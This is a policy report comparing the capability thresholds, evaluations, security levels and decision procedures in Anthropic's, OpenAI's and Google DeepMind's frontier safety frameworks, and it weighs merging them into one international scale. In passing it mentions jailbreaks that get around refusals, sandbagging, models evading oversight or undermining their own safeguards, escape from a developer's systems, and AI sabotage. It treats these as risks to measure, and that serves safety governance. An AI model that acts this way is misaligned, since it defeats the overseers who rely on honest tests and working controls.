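# Merging AI Developers' Capability Levels into One International Scale

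## Capability levels and the idea of one international scale

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build Claude, GPT and Gemini, three of the leading families of these models. Some of the abilities that make the models useful in a laboratory or a software company would also help someone trying to breed a pathogen or break into a power grid. Each developer has therefore published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards.

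Each company defined the levels in its own framework. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which now refer to sets of safeguards. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk it tracks. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower set called Tracked Capability Levels.

Crossing a threshold has consequences for a company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow its work, including pausing one kind of training for two weeks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools, it can find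 unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. An official in another country could have learned from the word "Critical" where Astra stood on OpenAI's scale, but not how it compared with a Claude or Gemini model. A common scale would be meant to provide that comparison.

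Companies have published such frameworks only since September 2023, when Anthropic issued the first. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. That same month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that designs tests of dangerous AI capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), of which nine contained capability thresholds. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on the companies' frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026).

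### If-then commitments

The frameworks share a conditional form. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer holds back the model until they are. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through an example from biology. (Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.)

One example of what Karnofsky calls a tripwire is a language model's ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer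 who cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

Neither safeguard is enough alone. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even perfect refusals would not protect against an outsider who had the weights, because that person could train the model to stop refusing.

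The conditional form is appealing partly for political reasons. Someone who expects the capability within a year and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can accept the same commitment, since the doubter expects it to require little beyond testing. But the commitment is only as firm as the promise to act once the capability appears, and Williams and Freund report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

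### How an evaluation approximates a threshold

The "if" half of an if-then commitment requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do a specified harmful thing or help a person do it. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter, METR's policy director, says the results are commonly used to set the thresholds at which a developer must tighten its information security.

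The ideal experiment for the biological tripwire, which nobody could run, would recruit capable people without relevant expertise and instruct them to produce and release a particular weapon. Everyone would get basic equipment, some time and money, textbooks and a search engine, and half would also get the model. The model would have the capability if the people using it succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the rest. The gap between the groups would be the model's uplift, the extra ability it gives someone compared with a stated baseline of other tools.

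Evaluators make do with substitutes, which Karnofsky ranks by cost and realism. At the expensive end, volunteers carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a pathogen that does not spread between people. In another design, a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat, which shows at which steps advice helps most. Evaluators can then draw questions for automated tests from the transcripts. At the cheap end, evaluators use simple sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind of evaluation when Karnofsky wrote.

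Inexpensive tests, such as sets of biology questions, are much better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. Answering biology questions is easier than coaching an amateur through making a weapon, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to manage the coaching, while one that does well may or may not manage it. Companies have relied on poor results to conclude that a model is below a threshold, which they call ruling the threshold out. As models improve, they produce fewer such results. In its February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

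Test results can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or did not give it tools that a real attacker would have. It may succeed because it memorized similar problems during training. Developers guard against underestimates by leaving a buffer, applying safeguards once a model seems close to the threshold. No one yet knows how wide the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold margin, but the company removed the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one.

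### Capability, risk and safeguard

Much of the disagreement over a common scale comes from failing to separate what a model can do, what harm is likely to follow, and what the developer does about it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts these in separate columns. In the biological row at the High threshold, the capability is that the model can give people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The risk is that terrorist attacks with such agents become significantly more likely and more frequent. The safeguards are security controls on the model and, before any release outside the company, protections against misuse.

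The same capability can pose different risks depending on how a model is deployed. If one laboratory offers a model to vetted biologists behind filters and another posts the weights of an identical model online, the second creates far more danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accounts for this by assessing risk before and after mitigations. Inherent risk is what the model could contribute to harm with no mitigations, and residual risk is what remains once they are applied.

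Whether a developer considers a model acceptable to deploy can also depend on what other companies have released. Google DeepMind notes that if similarly capable public models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what available models already pose. A competitor's careless release could therefore make a model more acceptable to deploy even though the model itself hasn't changed.

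*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. Companies presume that a model at a certain level poses an unacceptable risk if it has no protective measures. The proxy is practical because a developer can test a capability before release, whereas nobody can observe in advance the harm that would follow, such as how often biological attacks would occur once the model is available.

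Existing scales do not all rank the same thing. OpenAI ranks capabilities. Anthropic's ASLs classified both models and safeguards until October 2024, and now classify only safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends partly on use, because it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The same model could meet that threshold when a major AI company uses it but not when a hobbyist runs it on a laptop. Anyone merging the scales must first decide whether a tier, meaning one step on a shared scale, describes a model, a situation or a set of precautions.

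### Four meanings of harmonizing

Harmonizing the companies' levels could mean several things, and they differ a good deal in what the companies would have to give up.

The weakest is a table of equivalents. Each company keeps its own wording, and an outside body publishes a chart matching, for example, OpenAI's High threshold in biology with the nearest thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This would require nothing of the companies and would help people who read their reports. But the chart would depend on how its compiler read loosely worded thresholds, and some of the wording in METR's collection of excerpts is easy to misread. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to a "novice", which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft, which also has levels named High and Critical, treats a person with a science or engineering education as "medium-skilled"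 and puts meaningful help to that person, with a known weapon, at High. Comparable help to a "low-skilled" person counts as Critical. A compiler who took "novice" to mean "low-skilled" would match OpenAI's High with Microsoft's Critical, and would probably be wrong by a whole tier. The chart would also go out of date quickly, given that Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

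Shared definitions go further, since every developer would define the same threshold in the same words. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes that standards bodies such as ISO or the American agency NIST write a taxonomy of the component abilities that lead up to dangerous capabilities. Developers would then adopt it by reference in their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could first seek a preliminary consensus among developers.

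An early draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers, where possible, to define tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The later text that METR quotes has signatories define "appropriate" tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. California's law also lets large developers set their own thresholds, but requires them to publish how they define and assess those thresholds.

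Two developers could use the same definition and still reach different verdicts on the same model, because one might try a few prompts while the other spends weeks on expert prompting, further training and added tools. Shared tests would specify the tasks, the effort testers must put in and the result that counts as meeting the threshold. Pistillo cites British government guidance with roughly this aim, which is that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Developers' current approaches differ. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

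In the strongest version of a single scale, all developers with a model in a given tier would have the same duties. They would have to protect the weights to the same standard, meet the same conditions for release, and perhaps notify a government. Companies would lose the discretion they now have over what follows from a test result.

These four do not have to happen in order. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. It also urges countries to harmonize their governance, "including standards of evidence". States could in principle agree on how convincing such an argument must be without agreeing on a single tier.

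### Why a treaty might need tiers

Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. Anthropic gave a related reason for its 2026 rewrite, which is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful may determine how fast AI development moves. Anthropic now presents some of the more demanding measures, such as security near the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, as recommendations for the whole industry.

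A treaty could in theory extend such duties to every developer in the states that join. Its drafters would have to specify which models the duties cover. One established way to do this is a schedule, an annex that lists controlled items in classes, each with its own duties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals and their ingredients. A schedule of model tiers would let states put light duties on many models and heavy ones on a few. If the treaty allowed it, states could revise the tiers without renegotiating the main text.

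### Three positions

There are three positions on where such tiers should come from, or whether there should be any. One is that the international scale should grow out of the companies' own frameworks, which Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes as a testbed for practices that can feed into policy. Another is that outsiders should judge each developer's safety case instead of using fixed tiers. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats it as an aspiration still out of reach. The third is that governments should define the tiers themselves and require every developer to use them.

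## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind structure their levels

As of late 2026, each company sets out its levels in a separate document. Anthropic put version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on July 8, 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated that version as current in mid-November. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, is dated April 15, 2025. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026, and it was still the newest version on the company's list at the end of July.

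### What each level describes

OpenAI's structure comes closest to a scale. It covers three areas of danger, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and these terms have the same general meaning in every category. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In self-improvement, for example, a model reaches High when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

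OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, must be either immediate or irreversible, and must be something nobody could have caused at the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Capabilities that worry OpenAI but fall short of these criteria go into five Research Categories, which have no High or Critical threshold. These categories include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which are there because OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. The Research Categories are not levels, but they can change what a level requires. If a model has reached High in a tracked category and also tends to undermine its own safeguards, OpenAI may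 require a case that those safeguards work despite that tendency.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm in each domain, then sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. There are five CCLs: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks, one for harmful manipulation and two for AI research. A model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. All five are labelled "level 1", although no domain has a level 2 yet.

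Google DeepMind also has two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below these. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the other when it is so good at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it will significantly undermine human control.

"Critical" is therefore the top level on OpenAI's scale but the main working threshold at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's High level already concerns severe harm, so in the misuse domains a Google DeepMind CCL is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. OpenAI has no equivalent of Google DeepMind's TCLs, which cover lesser harm.

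Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table rather than as a series of ascending levels. The left column lists four thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, AI systems in positions where they could carry out catastrophic sabotage, and automated research. The middle column lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. The right column lists the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take, which it will not promise to take alone.

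The two sets of measures are close in the row for known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They are further apart for automated research. There, the industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the users were backed by leading states or included the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyze all its critical AI development work, run alignment tests, improve its internal searches for jailbreaks, and write reports on all of this for an outside expert to review.

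The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) also remain in the middle column. ASL-3 now refers to safeguards that Anthropic already runs, including classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls. A Claude model can run under ASL-3 protections without being an "ASL-3 model". Version 3.4 does not define ASL-4. An official who asked which ASL corresponds to OpenAI's High would be comparing a set of precautions with a model capability.

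Even Anthropic's thresholds do not all describe models. Its threshold for sabotage depends partly on how people use a system. Its threshold for automated research is met either if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at double its usual rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The second condition describes a research program. Google DeepMind's lower CCL for AI research is somewhat similar, because a model reaches it only after people have used it to speed up AI development.

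The three companies share vocabulary, but their lists of domains only partly overlap. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit its criteria, and it now handles them through its usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons in a CCL, OpenAI treats them only as a research topic, and Anthropic's two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

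### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new frontier model. For each test, it has set in advance an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The testers use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

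The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or weeks of probing by outside experts. The group does not have to follow the scores. A model could pass an indicative threshold and still be rated below High if the group decided that the test was poor.

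Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes each way the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, and the evidence of how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. For misuse, staff might argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The group then recommends deployment, more testing, or different conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, appoints the group's members, and can act without waiting for them. The board may reverse the decision.

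The safeguards OpenAI requires at High vary by category. In cybersecurity, it requires the same kinds of protection as in biology. It also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company, since a model that can break into other systems might also escape OpenAI's. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls. A treaty that borrowed the word "High" and attached one set of duties to it would therefore depart from OpenAI's practice.

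When a model reaches Critical in any category, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In April 2025 the company had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Version 2 therefore contains no standard for judging the protections around a Critical model such as GPT-6 Astra.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, although it may give a small group of trusted testers access without this assessment. For each later version, staff look at its size, origin and performance on general benchmarks, and repeat the full assessment only if the gains could undermine the earlier reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

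Google DeepMind calls its tests early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. It leaves this gap because models keep improving between assessments. Ideally, a model below the alert threshold at one assessment will not reach the CCL before the next. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the alert threshold.

A model that crosses an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL. Google DeepMind then carries out a closer analysis, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of mitigations, but if the analysis shows that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply be to reset the alert threshold. Alert thresholds and TCLs both lie below CCLs, but they are not the same step for the purposes of a common scale. An alert threshold signals that severe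 harm may soon be possible, whereas a TCL marks a capability for lesser harm that already needs some mitigation. Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for its CCLs.

Next, staff build safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. For a model at a CCL, they must also write a safety case. They may consider how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, and how well competitors protect theirs. Google DeepMind can release the model once "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify, finds the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, this check applies only to external release, but for AI research it also covers risky internal uses, such as having the model build security systems. If a model at a CCL poses a serious unresolved risk to the public, the company aims to tell the relevant governments.

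The evidence used to assess AI research abilities is also different. When evaluators test a model for cyberattack or weapons abilities, they have to allow for outsiders who try harder than they do to draw those abilities out. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to use its models for AI research, so it may rely on records of how much the models have sped up its own work. A rival or an inspector could hardly repeat that measurement without access to the company.

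Anthropic follows a different cycle, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and any internal ones whose risks significantly exceed those it has already covered. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company's experts weigh the evidence and write an argument, and Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will decide the matter.

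These arguments can be long. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That part also has a section on the report's limitations and one in which Claude reviews the assessment. For each kind of danger, Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed the threshold, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the industry, and how much risk remains. If it believes the benefits justify that risk, it must explain why.

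Employees comment on the draft, and at least 200 of them see the final report without redactions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve it.

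Outside reviewers see all or part of the report but do not vote. Anthropic must have a report reviewed when it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR disagreed about the threshold and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

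Anthropic has since declared the threshold met. On November 9, in documentation for its new model Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not believe the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, Zinner reports, it told American securities regulators that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because a forecast of doubled progress is enough to meet the threshold. But the duty to seek outside review applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not identify one. A scale that ranks models would therefore not have moved any existing Claude model up a tier.

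The consequences were not automatic either. Anthropic told the regulators that it was still evaluating the implications. One measure it had planned for this threshold was already largely in place. The goal was an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, ahead of schedule, at least for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons.

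The plan for this threshold does not include a pause, but Anthropic clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps toward legislation he proposes.

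The policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, and both depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until it matches them. Neither rule applies if some competitors are careless or Anthropic lacks such evidence about them. So whether Anthropic must delay a model depends on what it knows about other companies as well as on the model's tier.

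### How much harm counts

Each threshold reflects an idea of how bad an outcome must be, but only OpenAI puts numbers on it. OpenAI counts an outcome as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Google DeepMind bases the boundary between its CCLs and TCLs on the distinction between severe and significant harm, but gives no figure for either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It comes closest to a measure in the row on new chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events with consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

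Suppose a model helped someone carry out an attack that killed 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition clearly covers this. Anthropic's general description of catastrophe probably does not, unless the attack also destabilized governments or economies. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 5,000 deaths were severe or merely significant, and a reader could not check its answer against a published number.

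This would be one of the easier differences to remove, because states could agree on a number of deaths or a sum of money without first settling how to test a model. But a company might then have to maintain two definitions, as Anthropic already does. It keeps the plain meaning of "catastrophic" in its policy and deals with the specific thresholds in laws such as California's in separate compliance documents.

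### The RAND security levels

All three companies also link a model's capability to the protection of its weights. RAND, an American research organization, defines five security levels by the strength of attacker that each should withstand. These levels are the only outside scale that more than one of the three frameworks uses.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels the most. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, and level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For the three misuse CCLs it recommends "level 2+", a level it created by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. These measures include background checks, searches for tampering in training data, and round-the-clock staff to respond to intrusions. It doesn't recommend a security level for TCLs.

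Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not the specific measures in RAND's report, which RAND did not offer as a complete standard. "Level 3" therefore refers to the goal of the defenses. Two companies could both aim for level 3 and build quite different defenses, and the number would not show whether either had succeeded.

The recommended level also depends on more than who might want the weights. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in a model at its cyber CCL, but still recommends only 2+ because defenders could use automation too, society could adapt, and tighter security would slow innovation. It also recommends 2+ for weapons, in this case because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. Another company that accepted the same facts about attackers but gave more weight to theft than to lost innovation would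 choose a higher level.

Anthropic refers to RAND's levels only in its recommendations for the industry, which suggest security roughly in line with level 4 for new chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. Its own plan for new weapons is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses. ASL-3 does not exactly match Google DeepMind's 2+ either. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, whereas Google DeepMind added the plus sign partly because of insiders.

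Anthropic adds that developers should protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime, but that members of the regime need not treat one another as threats. If that is right, a treaty could not assign a fixed security level to each tier, because the level required would fall as the states with the best hackers joined, provided that the other members trusted them to comply.

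OpenAI defines its High standard by a list of practices and does not use RAND's levels. Staff should have access only to what their jobs require, more than one person should approve changes to critical systems, someone should be on call around the clock, and outside auditors should check the controls regularly. These practices follow general standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor could confirm that a company follows the practices but would have to judge separately which attackers they would stop.

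The closest the developers come to a shared number is level 4 security for AI that can automate AI research, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to it unilaterally. Google DeepMind can proceed with less if it judges its security adequate, for instance because its protections match those other developers apply to similar models.

### Which parts match

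| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels classify | What models can do, how people use them, and the pace of AI research; ASLs name existing safeguards | What a model or system can do | What a model can do and, in one case, what people have achieved with it |
| Number of levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | Two in each category, six in all | Five CCLs and two TCLs |
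| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; five Research Categories without thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Harm that counts as severe | Existential threats or destabilized global systems; no general figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", as opposed to "significant"; no figures |
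| What reaching a level triggers | The company's planned measures and a published risk argument; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyber, safeguards before deployment. Critical: a halt to development until standards exist | Mitigations and a review of remaining risk before release; a safety case at a CCL |
| Security | ASL-3 controls; about RAND level 4 recommended to the industry at two thresholds | A list of practices for High; no RAND level | Level 2+ for misuse; 3 and 4 for AI research |
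| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve some cases | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group; the board can reverse | An unnamed "governance function" |

The three companies' levels match best on chemical and biological weapons. All three describe help that a model could give a person and respond with safeguards on use and on the model's weights. An outside body could compare these thresholds without changing what they cover, though their wording might still set them at different levels of capability. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity thresholds can be compared in the same way, but Anthropic would have to write a new one to be included.

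Automated research thresholds are harder to merge, although all three companies have them. Some concern a model's ability to do researchers' work, and others concern how fast a company makes progress. A company could cross the second kind by using several tools together, none of which would stand out if an inspector tested it alone. A treaty that regulated only models would miss this, so its drafters might need to classify developers or projects as well for automated research.

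Each company also argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI in its Safeguards Reports, Google DeepMind in its safety cases and Anthropic in its Risk Reports. OpenAI and Google DeepMind write about a particular model or deployment, while Anthropic covers many models together and may publish months after releasing one of them. States that wanted comparable arguments would have to agree on when a developer must make one, and for which models.

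Other parts of the frameworks have no counterpart to merge with. ASL-3 belongs in a list of safeguards, next to OpenAI's High security practices and the RAND levels. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds help each company decide when to investigate further, and each company needs to be able to adjust them as its tests change. Google DeepMind's TCLs could become a lower tier in all three frameworks, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to cover harm that their frameworks currently leave out.

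Even the thresholds that do match may not form a single sequence of levels. When it revised its policy in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Under the current frameworks, OpenAI can rate a model High in cybersecurity and below High in biology, and Google DeepMind recommends different levels of security for different CCLs. A common scale would probably have to give each model a separate grade in each domain, as OpenAI does now.

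All three frameworks also have an escape clause that lets the company consider how well others protect similar models. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind can also take marginal risk into account, and Anthropic can do so if its board and trust approve. If states copied these clauses into a treaty along with the tiers, a single careless developer outside the treaty could loosen the duties of every developer it covers.

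## The case for building the scale from the companies' own frameworks

A government that wanted to write its own capability tiers would have to get much of the knowledge it needed from the companies it meant to regulate. Developers have the models before anyone else does, including versions that almost never refuse a request. They keep records of how much those models speed up research, and since 2023 they have paid people to work out which abilities would matter most to a terrorist or a hostile state.

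The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes that work. The Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts may begin with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for the steps at which a model could help the attacker. Or they may begin with something a model can do and consider how a person might misuse it. They then consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study comparable technologies until they have a scenario specific enough to test.

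Independent researchers do some of this work too, so the companies aren't the only ones with the expertise. But outsiders, including government institutes, need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how testing partnerships with the American and British institutes led the company to improve its systems.

Competing companies have also arrived at the same structure, in which a capability triggers a safeguard. Treaty drafters could begin with wording that several companies already apply to real models and have revised after finding faults in it, whereas tiers invented by diplomats would be untested.

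Some safeguards also have little value unless every developer adopts them, as Google DeepMind notes. Suppose one company builds filters that reliably stop its model from helping with a pathogen, while another offers an equally capable model without them. An attacker will use the unprotected model. The careful company has paid for the filters and perhaps lost customers, and the public is hardly safer. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to want a common scale, because it would apply to their competitors too.

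### Where the large developers agree

Merging tiers requires agreement on what a tier measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. It is easy to check, but better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, and some large models have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore recommends it at most as a first filter. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable data for frontier AI.

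Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds, which are less closely tied to danger, and risk thresholds, which are harder to measure. By early 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common kind in the companies' frameworks, though Meta starts from scenarios of harm and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one. The leading American companies have therefore mostly converged on a scale that ranks what models can do. Anthropic's current thresholds for sabotage and automated research are partial exceptions.

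The Forum also reports an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behavior, which includes models that pursue their own aims and models that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three. The Forum says a danger belongs in a framework if the model adds something beyond existing tools and the harm would be severe and widespread, has a credible path, and could be too sudden or too permanent to fix afterwards. OpenAI's five criteria are similar.

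The members' frameworks typically apply two kinds of threshold in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology. A model that crosses it must then meet a threshold for acceptable deployment or further training, which depends on the safeguards, the planned release and how well society could cope. This division makes a common scale look more feasible, because the companies could share the capability threshold while each company, or its government, made its own judgment about deployment.

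The companies' frameworks agree most closely on biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the six members' frameworks contain slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses it when it gives people with little scientific training significant help, beyond what other resources offer, in getting, making or using a biological weapon. The Forum reached this wording by comparing the frameworks and talking with people from universities, companies and governments.

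It then lists five abilities that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. The model might generate or judge ideas for biological threats through expert-level reasoning, help someone acquire materials and equipment, help design a weapon, help release it, or carry out biological research on its own. The Forum suggests tests for each ability. Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks can show whether a model can do research by itself, biosecurity experts can test how well it generates ideas, and uplift studies can measure how much it helps a beginner fix a failing protocol.

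This is a draft of a shared definition with some guidance on shared tests, which goes well beyond a table of equivalents. But the Forum says a company should mainly treat the threshold as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards, because advice alone doesn't give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials.

### What each company still decides

The draft leaves open most of what would make two companies reach the same verdict on a model. Each member requires the model's help to be "significant," "meaningful," "material" or something similar, but nobody has agreed how much help that is. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their judgment, and that this may make it harder to compare companies reliably.

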